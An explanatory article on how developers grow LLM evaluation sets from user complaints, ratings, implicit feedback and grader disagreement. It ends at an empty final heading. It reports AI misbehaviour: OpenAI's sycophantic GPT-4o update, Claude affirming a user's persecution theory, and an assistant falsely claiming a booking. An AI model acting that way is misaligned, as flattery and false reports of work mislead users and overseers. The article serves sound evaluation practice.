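# How developers grow an LLM evaluation set from production failures, outliers and underrepresented topics

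## What a growing evaluation set is and why a fixed one goes out of date

An evaluation set is a collection of test cases that developers run repeatedly on a system built on a large language model (LLM), such as a customer-support assistant, to check whether it does what they want. They usually write the first version before launch, from guesses about what users will ask. After launch, they can draw on a better source, *production traffic*, which is the conversations and tasks that real users bring to the system. Developers grow the set by adding cases from that traffic, especially from conversations that went wrong, and by removing cases that no longer fit the product.

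An imaginary online shop has a support assistant that handles 50,000 conversations a month. In 2,000 of them the assistant fails the customer, for instance by quoting an old refund rule or promising a delivery date it can't know. The team doesn't know how many conversations fail, because nobody reads them all. It has only a few complaints and the assistant's score on 50 test cases written before launch.

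### What a case contains and how developers run it

A *case* is one test, made up of an input, any state the system needs (an order in the database, the text of the refund policy), and a rule for what counts as a pass. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sketches a case the shop could use with few changes, in which a frustrated customer wants a refund. To pass, the assistant has to verify the customer's identity, process a refund of no more than $100 and send a confirmation, all within ten turns. Afterwards, the database has to show the ticket as resolved and the refund as processed. The reply also has to show empathy, explain the outcome clearly and be based on the policy the assistant looked up.

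A *grader* is the code, person or model that decides pass or fail. Code can check the database, but assessing empathy takes judgement. A language model used as a grader is called an *LLM judge*. Graders often work from the *trace*, the full record of one session, including messages, retrieved documents and tool calls (the commands the assistant sends to other software). But the trace alone can mislead. A travel assistant may write that it has booked a flight when no reservation exists, so Anthropic recommends checking the end state as well as the conversation.

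The same input can also produce a good reply on one run and a bad one on the next, so developers run each case several times. If the assistant passes a case on 75% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it passes three in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%. The 42% is the more relevant figure for a shop whose customers expect the right answer every time.

Evaluation cases serve two purposes, and it helps to keep a separate set for each. A *regression set* holds cases the system should already pass, so the team can detect when old failures return. Its pass rate should be near 100%, and a drop means something broke. A *capability set* holds cases the system often fails, so the team can measure improvement.

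Product tests differ from the public benchmarks on which AI companies report scores for new models. A benchmark compares general-purpose models on shared tasks, such as graduate-level science questions, while a product test covers one product, including its prompts, document search and application code. hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a list of answers by Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach a course on the subject, gives the example of an assistant that cancels orders. The developers need to know whether it picks the right order and waits for the cancellation to go through before telling the customer. A high science score helps little with this, since the benchmark's makers had no access to the shop's systems. Benchmarks can still help a team choose a model to start from.

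### Why a fixed set loses value

A fixed evaluation set goes out of date partly because users' prompts change. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) measured this change in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*. They used WildChat, a collection of about a million queries sent to OpenAI models through a free service between April 2023 and May 2024. They kept the English opening messages, split them into twelve periods, and compared earlier messages with later ones using MAUVE, a score that is near 1 when two collections of text are similar. Earlier and later messages scored 0.54 on average, compared with 0.96 for random samples from the whole pool, and the scores fell as the time between them grew. In a small sample of pairs that the researchers read, the later messages tended to be longer and to include explicit instructions about format, while the earlier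 ones were more casual.

WildChat's users came for a free general chatbot, so the size of the drift probably doesn't carry over to a shop, where most people ask about a delivery or a refund. But the differences between places matter to a shop that plans to expand. Messages from different places, such as California and Tokyo, scored only 0.05 for similarity, a far bigger difference than between messages a year apart. A team that opens the assistant to a new country can expect its 50 cases to go out of date almost immediately.

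The product and its rules also change, which makes stored answers wrong. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined five public sets of factual questions released between 2017 and 2023 and picked out the questions whose answers change over time. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the stored answers to those questions were out of date, depending on the set. One set still listed China as the world's most populous country, so a model that answered "India" was marked wrong. The percentages are approximate because the automated lookup of current facts was right about 90% of the time in a hand check. For a shop, nearly every fact is time-sensitive. If the refund window shrinks from 30 days to 14, a grader with the old answer will reject "14 days" and accept "30 days".

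The stored state in a case can also go out of date, and this is harder to notice. One of the five sets supplies a passage of text with each question, and Jiang and colleagues found that models agreed more with the outdated answers when they had the passage to read. Similarly, if a shop's case includes last year's policy page, the assistant reads the old page, gives the old answer, and passes.

Sometimes the change comes from the model's supplier. *What We Learned from a Year of Building with LLMs (Part II)* (Yan, Bischof and colleagues, 2024) reports that the company Voiceflow saw a 10% drop on a task of classifying what users wanted when it moved from one version of GPT-3.5 to a later one. Voiceflow noticed the drop because it already had tests. Old cases still catch the failures they describe, but they can't catch new kinds of failure that a new model introduces.

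A fixed set also goes out of date because the team improves its system against those cases until it passes nearly all of them. Researchers call this saturation when it happens on public benchmarks. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) define it as the point where the leading models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and near the best that any model has reached. Their saturation index is exp(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap between the scores of the best and fifth-best models divided by the standard error of that gap. The index is 1 when the two scores are equal, about 0.37 when they are one standard error apart, and about 0.02 when they are two apart.

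Nearly half of the 60 benchmarks studied showed saturation, and older ones showed it more often. The exact share depends on how the standard error is calculated. The study used the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, to keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, and this makes scores look harder to tell apart. Other choices left the ranking of benchmarks much the same but moved most benchmarks to a different saturation band.

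A product team comparing versions of one system has the same problem. If the old and new prompts both pass all 50 cases, the team can't tell from the set which is better. Such a set can also hide progress. Anthropic reports that the code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's tests were one-shot coding problems and the model's gains were on longer tasks.

Last, developers can only write the tests that occur to them. Often the same people write the prompt and the tests, so a request they never thought of is missing from both, and the score doesn't reflect the gap. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2025) reports interviews with practitioners who described "unknown unknowns" that kept turning up once people used their systems. Advice differs on how much to write in advance. Anthropic recommends building tests for planned abilities before the system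 has them. The advice on hamel.dev is generally against this, on the grounds that nobody can foresee how a language model will fail, with an exception for firm rules such as never mentioning a competitor. The disagreement is mostly about the first version of the set, since both recommend adding real failures once there are some.

### From software bugs to production conversations

Programmers were turning bugs into tests long before language models existed. The developers of SQLite, a widely used database engine, do not count a reported bug as fixed until they have added tests that would expose it, a practice that has given them thousands of regression tests. *E-Test* (Qiu, 2025) proposes extending ordinary software test suites with situations that appear in production and that no existing test covers, even if nobody has reported a bug.

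Machine-learning developers traditionally collected a large body of data, trained a model on most of it and held back the rest as the evaluation set. Josh Tobin, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the evaluation company Gantry, explained why this does not work for LLM applications in *Evaluating LLM-based Applications*, a workshop that the MLOps Community, a forum for machine-learning engineers, posted on 20 June 2023. Most developers did not train the model they use, so they have no training data to hold back, and what their users send will differ from the model's training data anyway (Tobin, 2023). He advised starting with a handful of examples that are hard or unlike the rest, and having a language model generate more. A test input that a model writes in place of a user is a *synthetic input*.

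After that, he told his audience, the set should never stand still. He named five places to look for new cases in production:

- what users dislike
- what annotators dislike, if the team has any (annotators are people who review and label outputs)
- what another model dislikes
- outliers relative to the current evaluation set
- topics that the current set underrepresents

The word "dislike" is his. The list does not include disagreement, a separate signal in which two annotators or two models reach different verdicts on the same output. An *outlier* is a trace unlike the cases in the set, which is how Tobin uses the word, or unlike most production traffic. Underrepresented topics are gaps in *coverage*, which is how well the set represents the topics, users and failure modes that occur in production. A *failure mode* is a recurring kind of failure, such as quoting an outdated refund rule.

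Part of the list slightly predates the workshop. *LLMOps* (Tobin, 2023), the published summary of a lecture from 9 May 2023, already mentions user dislikes and underrepresented topics. Tobin called his sources heuristics and gave no figures on which finds the most failures. He was also showing a product his company built for the purpose.

His demonstration used a toy grammar corrector. He had a model generate ten ungrammatical sentences, and the corrector got full marks on all of them. He then opened a batch of production data, some of it made up, and found messages in French. The corrector was translating some of them into English, a fault the original ten sentences had not revealed. Tobin added four of the French messages to the set and added an instruction to the prompt to keep the user's language. He described how he would run the old and new prompts on all fourteen cases, with an extra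 check that the output was in the same language as the input, but he ran out of time before he could show the comparison.

The advice has since become common. Yan and colleagues recommended in 2024 that teams read a sample of inputs and outputs every day and write a test as soon as they spot a new problem. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a bank of test questions that grows from three sources: sessions in which the company's staff use the product, reviews of releases held back or rolled back because of test results, and adversarial prompts.

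### The loop, once through

Suppose the shop has just cut its refund window from 30 days to 14.

1. Find. A customer complains that the assistant promised a refund on day 20 and a clerk then refused it. The team doesn't rely on complaints alone. It also reads a *random sample*, meaning traces drawn with equal probability, whatever any warning signal says about them.
2. Review. Someone who knows the shop's rules reads the trace and writes down what went wrong. The reviewer's own standards may move at this stage. hamel.dev gives the example of an assistant that correctly passes refund requests to a human, as the policy requires; only after reading several such conversations might a reviewer see how much the process frustrates customers. *Criteria drift* is the name for this change in a reviewer's idea of a good output as they see more outputs.
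3. Convert. The team turns the trace into a case: the customer's question, an order that arrived 20 days ago, the current policy, and a rule that the reply must not offer a refund. Anthropic's test of a good case is that two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict.
4. Run. The assistant fails the new case on most attempts, which confirms that the case reproduces the problem. For now it belongs in the capability set.
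5. Fix. The old policy page turns out to be still among the documents the assistant searches. The team deletes it and runs the whole set again, old cases included, in case the repair broke something else. Once the assistant passes the new case reliably, the case moves to the regression set.
6. Retire. When the shop changes its refund window again, the team corrects the case or deletes it. Cost matters here as well. The advice on hamel.dev is to run a test less often, or drop it, if everything keeps passing, and to be quicker about this with an expensive LLM judge than with a few lines of code. A costly test for a grave failure, such as leaking confidential information, can still earn its place before every release.

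## Learning from user complaints

The shop found its outdated refund rule because a customer complained. Complaints are the easiest way to find new cases, since they arrive without anyone looking for them. Anthropic advises teams with a live product to go through the bug tracker and the support queue, turn reported failures into cases, and start with the ones that affect users most.

A complaint is one form of user feedback. *Explicit feedback* is a judgement that users deliberately give the developers, for instance through a thumbs-down button or a support form. *Implicit feedback* is what the developers infer from what users do next, such as rephrasing a question. Researchers disagree about how to classify a message like "that's wrong" when a customer types it into the chat. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists corrections as explicit feedback, while *User Feedback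 in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) treats them as implicit. "Implicit" fits better here, because the customer is talking to the assistant and the developers have to find the message in the traces.

### Ratings

Users can rate individual replies, usually with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. A thumbs down with the trace attached directs a reviewer to a reply worth reading, but few users rate replies. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied a coding assistant used by Google's own developers. Over nine weeks, the 372 developers in the sample sent about 36,000 messages in 6,300 conversations. They rated about 200 replies, covering 0.6% of the messages and 2% of the conversations.

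Ratings also depend on more than whether the answer was right. In the logs of a health-coaching assistant, *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) found an average rating of 4.25 for replies that arrived within ten seconds and 3.98 for those that took more than thirty. The difference is small, but a team that compares two versions of its assistant by average rating could choose the faster one over the more accurate one.

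Users also sometimes give good ratings to conversations that failed. For *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026), college students submitted their ChatGPT conversations through a browser extension for two weeks, with a note on what they wanted and how it went, and a rating from 1 to 5. The 194 usable conversations averaged 4.19, yet in 45 of them (23.1%) the student's own note or rating showed that the goal hadn't been met. One student gave a 4 to a long conversation and noted that about 10% of the content was inaccurate. Conversations with factual errors averaged 3.57, against 2.80 for those in which ChatGPT misunderstood the request, perhaps because the students caught only some of the errors. The students chose what to submit, so 23.1% isn't a failure rate for ChatGPT, but the study does show that a team that relies on its average rating could miss failures.

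### Support tickets

A support ticket records the customer's account of what happened. Customers often write it days later and include an order number that developers can use to find the trace. The ticket can also describe consequences that aren't in the conversation, such as a refund that a clerk refused or a parcel that never came.

Anthropic says that user feedback is sparse and self-selected, that it leans towards severe problems, and that users rarely explain why something failed. Tickets have all of these weaknesses. A customer who writes that the assistant lied about a refund may be angry at a policy that the assistant explained correctly, so a reviewer has to compare the ticket with the trace and the policy before writing a case from it.

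### Rephrasing, retrying and correcting

Users give far more feedback in their conversations than through rating buttons. Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 34 from WildChat and the rest from LMSYS, a collection from a website where people compare models. They sorted negative feedback into four types: rephrasing the request, saying that the answer is wrong, saying that it is wrong and how to fix it, and asking for something missing. A fifth type, praise, was rare.

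In the LMSYS conversations, 43 of 74 second messages contained feedback, as did 24 of the 25 messages from the fifth onwards. Those rates are probably higher than in ordinary traffic, because the conversations came from an earlier study that had already found feedback in them. The labelling is also partly subjective. Two annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback and 0.60 on its exact type (kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement).

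Estimates of how common feedback is in larger collections vary widely. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o classify the user messages in WildChat. It labelled 26.5% as new attempts with feedback, 4.8% as bare repeats of the same request, and 1.25% as praise. Sharma and colleagues cite a dataset in which just under 4% of about a million ChatGPT conversations contained any feedback. Much of the difference probably comes from the definition, since Jin and colleagues included users who only refined or clarified a request. By that definition, a shop customer who adds a forgotten order number has given feedback, though the assistant did nothing wrong.

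Each kind of behaviour can mislead. A customer who rephrases a question may have worded it badly the first time. One who sends the same message twice may have been unhappy with the reply, or may have thought the page had frozen. Corrections are the most useful because they often contain the right answer, but users can be mistaken too. In one message that *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) classes as frustrated, a student argues that ChatGPT must be wrong because a friend got 84 out of 100.

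### Finding feedback automatically

Nobody at the shop can read 50,000 conversations a month, so the team might use a language model to search them for unhappy customers. Nam and colleagues did this with a general sentiment prompt and found negative sentiment in about 7% of developers' messages and positive sentiment in about 1%, together more than 13 times as much feedback as the thumbs ratings provided. The model's labels matched human labels 75% of the time on a hand-checked sample. It often misclassified pasted error messages as anger, so the researchers used a model to separate the developer's own words from the pasted log and classified only those words. The shop would have the same problem with customers who paste a courier's "DELIVERY FAILED" notice.

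Polite disappointment is harder to detect. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya et al., 2026) tested detectors on 107 ChatGPT conversations in which the users themselves had marked the replies that disappointed them. Of the 824 user messages, 17.8% came right after such a reply, and the detectors had to identify these from the text. They were scored by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged messages that are correct, averaged over settings from strict to lenient. Random guessing would score 17.8%, and the best detectors reached about 33%.

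GPT-5.1 scored about 26% when it saw only the user's message, and about 20% when it also saw the preceding reply. The researchers attribute the drop to the model mistaking ordinary changes of topic for dissatisfaction. The user's own previous message was more helpful context, raising the score of a detector that looks for unusual messages from 20% to 33%. For example, one user asked for an Instagram bio for a watch shop and then wrote only "SHORTER", which is easier to recognise as a complaint next to the first request.

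Liu and colleagues got similarly modest results with GPT-4o-mini. When it labelled whole conversations, 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback, and it found only 36% of all the feedback. At these rates, a flag is a good reason to read a trace, but an unflagged conversation may still have gone badly.

### Deciding which feedback belongs in the set

Some feedback is about one person's taste. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. In the paper, a model judged that 47.9% of the negative feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of its decisions. For the shop, a request for shorter replies is a preference, but a customer who points out that the refund window is now 14 days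 has found a failure.

Researchers also disagree about how much the content of a complaint helps. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite disappointing answers, once with the user's complaint and once from the original question alone. They compared the two versions using a reward model, which is trained to score answers. On the LMSYS data, the version written with the complaint scored higher only 48% of the time when the reward model was given the complaint, and 19% when it wasn't.

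Don-Yehiya and colleagues think that such comparisons miss real repairs. They checked whether each rewrite fixed the problem the user had raised. On 1,000 real examples, a larger model fixed the problem 89% of the time when given the complaint and 70% without it. A smaller model fixed it 53% of the time with the complaint and 26% without. The researchers then took the pairs in which only the rewrite made with the complaint had fixed the problem, and asked an LLM judge which answer was better. The judge chose the repaired answer in only 34% of the larger model's pairs and 54% of the smaller model's.

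The figures from real conversations are rough because a model also decided what counted as fixed, and its decisions agreed poorly with human ones (a kappa of 0.24). In a cleaner experiment, with errors planted in good answers, the kappa was 0.81. The judge still chose the repaired answer in only 55% of the larger model's pairs, compared with 81% of the smaller model's.

The rule for passing an evaluation case should therefore cover the specific problem the user complained about, as it did in the shop's refund case. A judge asked only which of two replies is better may well pick the friendlier one, even if that reply gives the old refund window.

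### Users who leave

A trace ends the same way whether the user gave up or got what they needed. In the student study, 30% of conversations with follow-up messages failed, compared with 12% of those that ended after one exchange. Conversations with follow-ups are therefore a reasonable place to look for failures, but searching users' reactions will miss the failures in single-exchange conversations, which contain no reactions.

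One student told Ojewale and colleagues that it was "too much work to continue troubleshooting so I stopped". Another got frustrated and went back to simple tasks that ChatGPT handled well. The second reaction may be worse for a team that watches its failure rate. If users stop bringing the assistant hard problems, the rate falls even though the assistant hasn't improved, and the team no longer gets the traces it could have turned into hard test cases.

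Surveys also suggest that many people don't complain. In one reported in *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025), 11 respondents said they ignored false output from AI tools, 11 said they stopped using the tool, and one said they told the model about its mistake.

Anger gives some warning that a user will leave. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* found that frustrated messages were among the strongest predictors that a student would stop using ChatGPT. At Google the link was much weaker, with a correlation of 0.15 between a developer's average sentiment in one four-week period and whether they came back in the next. The shop can find better evidence of failures in its other records. If a customer closes the chat and phones about the same order the next day, the assistant probably didn't solve the problem.

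### What the shop's complaints contain

Suppose customers report 5% of the shop's 2,000 failures. They also complain about 0.25% of the 48,000 conversations that went well, because they dislike the policy or misread the reply. The team then receives 100 complaints about failures and 120 about good conversations, so fewer than half of the complaints are about failures. The other 1,900 failures go unreported.

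The number of complaints is also a poor guide to the number of failures. The shop gets complaints about 0.44% of conversations, while the assistant fails in 4%. The complaint rate can change even if the assistant stays the same. Sharma and colleagues had 20 people do tasks with ChatGPT and with a version whose interface helped them give feedback. The participants gave more and better feedback with the second version. If a new feedback form doubled both of the shop's reporting rates, the team would get 440 complaints, twice as many as before, about the same assistant.

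So far the example assumes that customers report every failure mode equally often, which is unlikely. Suppose the 2,000 failures fall into two kinds. In 500 conversations, the assistant promises a delivery date, the date passes, and the customer notices. In the other 1,500, it tells customers with a damaged item to pay for return postage, although the shop's policy is to cover it. Most of these customers pay and never learn of the mistake.

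| What happened | Conversations a month | Complaints | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong delivery date | 500 | 80 | 16% |
| Wrong postage rule | 1,500 | 20 | 1.3% |
| No failure | 48,000 | 120 | 0.25% |
| Total | 50,000 | 220 | 0.44% |

This is *reporting bias*, where some failures are much more likely than others to reach the team. The postage mistake is three times as common as the delivery mistake but produces a quarter as many complaints. If the team writes 50 new cases in proportion to the reported failures, 40 will cover delivery dates and 10 will cover postage. If it writes them in proportion to all the failures that occur, about 12 will cover delivery dates and 38 will cover postage.

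The bias also makes a fix look more effective than it is. If the team fixes the delivery problem completely, complaints about real failures fall by 80%, from 100 to 20, but failures fall by only 25%. The remaining 1,500 failures cost customers money every month, and the complaint log gives the team little reason to look for them.

Language models often make mistakes that users can't notice, because they write false statements as fluently as true ones. In a survey for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 14% of participants weren't sure whether a false statement from a language model had ever affected them. The 68% who said one had knew only about the false statements they caught. Reading complaints more carefully won't reveal the mistakes users missed, so *How do I surface problematic traces for review beyond user feedback?* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) recommends random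 samples alongside user feedback. A team also can't estimate the overall failure rate from cases built on complaints unless it corrects for how it chose them.

New problems are also slow to show up in complaints. If the shop's monthly total of about 220 complaints varies by chance alone, it will typically swing by about 15, the square root of 220. A new fault that spoils 200 conversations, reported at the usual 5%, adds only 10 complaints. Sorting complaints by topic and assistant version makes such a fault easier to see. If the shop normally gets two complaints a month about gift cards, ten more will stand out.

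Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes this problem at a much larger scale. Users began reporting worse answers from Claude in early August 2025, but at first the company had trouble distinguishing the reports from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent, and found three infrastructure bugs.

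### Users who reward flattery

Developers need to examine positive feedback as carefully as complaints. Liu and colleagues found that prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random prompts. When they inspected them, they found that users were often praising the model for complying with a request it should have refused.

Users also tend to approve of responses that agree with them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions. In some, Claude confirmed a user's elaborate theory of persecution. Conversations where these risks were moderate or severe got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share fell well below average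 when users had acted on Claude's advice or messages and showed signs of regret, but it stayed high when users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. The study doesn't show how the same users would have rated a franker answer, but it suggests that a team that looks for failures only among thumbs-down conversations will miss some serious ones.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

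In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it much more *sycophantic*, or inclined to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Before launching the update, OpenAI ran its stored evaluations, including tests of behaviour, and the results were generally positive. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their ratings and usage with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company relied on the evaluation and A/B test results and launched.

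The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. OpenAI watched early usage, user feedback and internal signals over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear the model wasn't behaving as intended. The company changed the model's system prompt that night and began returning users to the previous version on Monday. Its account doesn't include the number of people who complained or any quotes from them.

OpenAI gives two reasons why its tests missed the sycophancy. None of the evaluations that decided whether to launch measured it, although the company had discussed the risk and had research under way on related behaviour. The A/B test also didn't measure it in enough detail. Together, these gaps were more serious because the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward that had been keeping sycophancy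 in check. An A/B test based on ratings was unlikely to catch the problem in a model that had learned to earn them. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

Afterwards OpenAI began adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. It also said it would treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B test looks good and the only evidence is testers' judgement. It planned to let users opt in to an early-testing phase and give direct feedback.

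### The Claude Code regressions

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent, which reads and edits a developer's files. In spring 2026, its users correctly reported problems that tests took longer to detect. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces weeks of complaints to three separate changes.

1. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long pauses had made the program look frozen. Users said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.
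2. On 26 March, it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn. Users reported that Claude was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools, and Anthropic believes the bug also explains why some ran through their usage limits faster than expected. It fixed the bug on 10 April.
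3. On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless a task needed more. Combined with other changes to the prompt, this made the code worse. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its staff's use reproduced the problems. Users who blame themselves for a problem have little reason to report it, and LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) reports that some users wrongly assumed the fault was their own.

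The tests failed to prevent the three problems for different reasons. For the reasoning default, they correctly showed slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits, but Anthropic misjudged which of the two users cared about more, and no extra test case would have settled that. The bug got past code review, several kinds of automated test and internal use because it appeared only in sessions that had been left idle. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most sessions even when staff tested the public version. Several weeks of testing the length limit showed no decline. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines of the prompt to see what each one did, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop.

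Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and it continues to test the effect of individual lines. For changes that might make the model less capable, it promised broader tests, a waiting period and a gradual release. More of its staff will also use the same version as the public. These measures don't include a specific test for the second fault. A simple test could start a task, leave the session idle for over an hour, resume it for several turns, and check that the agent still has its earlier reasoning.

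Anthropic credits the repairs to users who sent reports through the program's feedback command or posted specific examples that its engineers could reproduce. Such reports are the easiest to turn into test cases because they already contain most of the input. Descript, which makes video-editing software, has built replayable tests from real users' projects and uses signs of dissatisfaction to decide what to improve, according to the summary of a 2026 conference talk, *Evals for subjective, stateful agents*. The tests give results on a new model in under six hours.

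## Using disagreement to find hard cases

Customers complain only if they notice that something went wrong. The shop's customers rarely noticed that they had paid return postage they didn't owe, so the team needs a signal that doesn't depend on them, such as disagreement. When two people, two models, or a person and a model reach different verdicts on the same trace, the trace is worth reading because either one verdict is wrong or the team's rules don't settle the question.

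In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how often the majority verdict is wrong when models disagree. Nine language models judged whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted the answer chosen by most of 100 people as correct. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. When at least one dissented, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time, so a split verdict was about four times as likely to be wrong. The models split on 681 of the 1,000 pairs, which is a lot for a reviewer to read, but Kohli had deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree.

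### Query by committee

The idea comes from *active learning*, a branch of machine learning in which the program chooses which examples a person should label. Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed a method called *query by committee* in 1992. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan (2011), in *Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers*, describe a simple version:

1. Take an unlabelled example at random.
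2. Pick at random two models that both fit all the labels collected so far.
3. If the two models disagree about the example, ask a person to label it.

When two models disagree on an example, its label shows that at least one of them is wrong and rules out every other model that made the same wrong prediction. Freund and colleagues proved in 1997 that, under some assumptions, choosing examples by disagreement requires exponentially fewer labels than choosing them at random.

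With more than two voters, there are degrees of disagreement. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan measure them with *vote entropy*:

*H* = −Σ (*v*/*k*) log₂(*v*/*k*)

Here *k* is the number of voters, *v* is the number who chose a particular verdict, and the sum runs over all the verdicts that got a vote. If three graders split 2 to 1, the entropy is −(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3), or 0.92 bits. If they all agree, it is 0. With three voters and a choice of pass or fail, those are the only possible values, so the team can just list the traces with a split vote. With a larger panel, the team can rank traces by entropy. Five voters who split 4 to 1 give 0.72 bits, and a 3 to 2 split gives 0.97, so the team would read the 3 to 2 traces first.

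Models in a committee can agree on a prediction even when the outcome is uncertain. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan give the example of a coin that lands heads 55% of the time. A model that has seen enough flips always predicts heads and is wrong 45% of the time, and more flips won't improve it. The models in a committee would all predict heads, so selecting examples by disagreement wouldn't waste labels on the coin.

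A product team can't rely on this property because its committee consists of its own staff and whatever models it can buy, rather than models that fit the same labels. They may well disagree on a question that no label can settle. Another difference is that the shop's team uses the label to write a case, while active learning uses it to train the next committee.

In *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, Husain and Shankar (2025) describe a looser form of active learning for production traffic. In Shankar's demonstration, the coding agent Claude Code groups the traces and picks examples from each group. Whenever she labels an example, the agent updates its list of failure modes and searches for similar traces or for different failures.

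### Disagreement between people

To find disagreements, the team has two human annotators label the same traces without seeing each other's verdicts. For example, each might mark 40 of 200 traces (20%) as failures.

| | Second annotator: pass | Second annotator: fail |
|---|---|---|
| **First annotator: pass** | 145 | 15 |
| **First annotator: fail** | 15 | 25 |

The annotators agreed on 170 of the 200 traces (85%), but most of that agreement came from replies that were obviously fine. Of the 55 traces that at least one annotator marked as a fail, they agreed on only 25.

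*Cohen's kappa* corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. Two annotators who each failed a random 20% of traces would both pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of them and both fail 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would agree on 68%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could be:

κ = (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.53

These annotators' agreement is therefore only about halfway between chance and perfect. Cohen's kappa works for two annotators. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend Fleiss' kappa for larger groups in which everyone labels every item, and Krippendorff's alpha if some annotators skip some items. A low value indicates that the labels are unreliable, but the team has to read the 30 disputed traces to find out why.

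Many teams have only one annotator. Hamel.dev advises most small and medium-sized companies to give one expert the final say on quality, which avoids conflicts but also removes disagreement between annotators as a source of hard cases. The expert can still disagree with their own earlier verdicts. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a study in which annotators were inconsistent about 25% of the time across four language tasks. The shop's expert could relabel some old traces without looking at the first verdicts. A changed verdict may be a slip or a sign of criteria drift.

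### Disagreement between models

The team can also have a second model answer the same customer and compare the two replies. Good replies can differ in wording, so the comparison should cover decisions, such as whether the customer gets a refund and how much. Both models need the same order record and policy, so that they don't disagree merely because one lacks a fact.

A cheaper method is to have the second model read the first model's answer and measure how surprised it is. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, take the probability that the second model gives to each token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer and compute

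exp(−average of log *p*)

A high score suggests an error. The score would be 2 if the second model gave every token a probability of one half, and 10 if it gave every token a probability of one tenth.

In a test with seven small models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, a wrong answer got a higher disagreement score than a right one 73% of the time. The first model's uncertainty about its own answer achieved 59%, and guessing would give 50%. On trivia questions, the first model's own uncertainty did better in several model pairings. Having the second model write its own answer detects errors more reliably, but it takes 10 to 100 times as much compute.

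A single model can also give different answers to the same question if the team runs it several times. Varying answers are a reason to look at a trace, but consistent answers are weak evidence of correctness. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed experiments in which graduate students drew 50 answers to each question from OpenAI models. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a graduate-level science question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and newer models make fewer mistakes, but any model can give the same wrong answer on every run.

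A second model also raises false alarms. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), models reviewed other models' work, and about 9% of their false alarms seemed to come from the reviewer's training data. Most of these wrongly claimed that a feature or tool didn't exist. A reviewing model that can't see the shop's catalogue could raise the same kind of false alarm about a product launched last week.

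### Disagreement between a judge and a person

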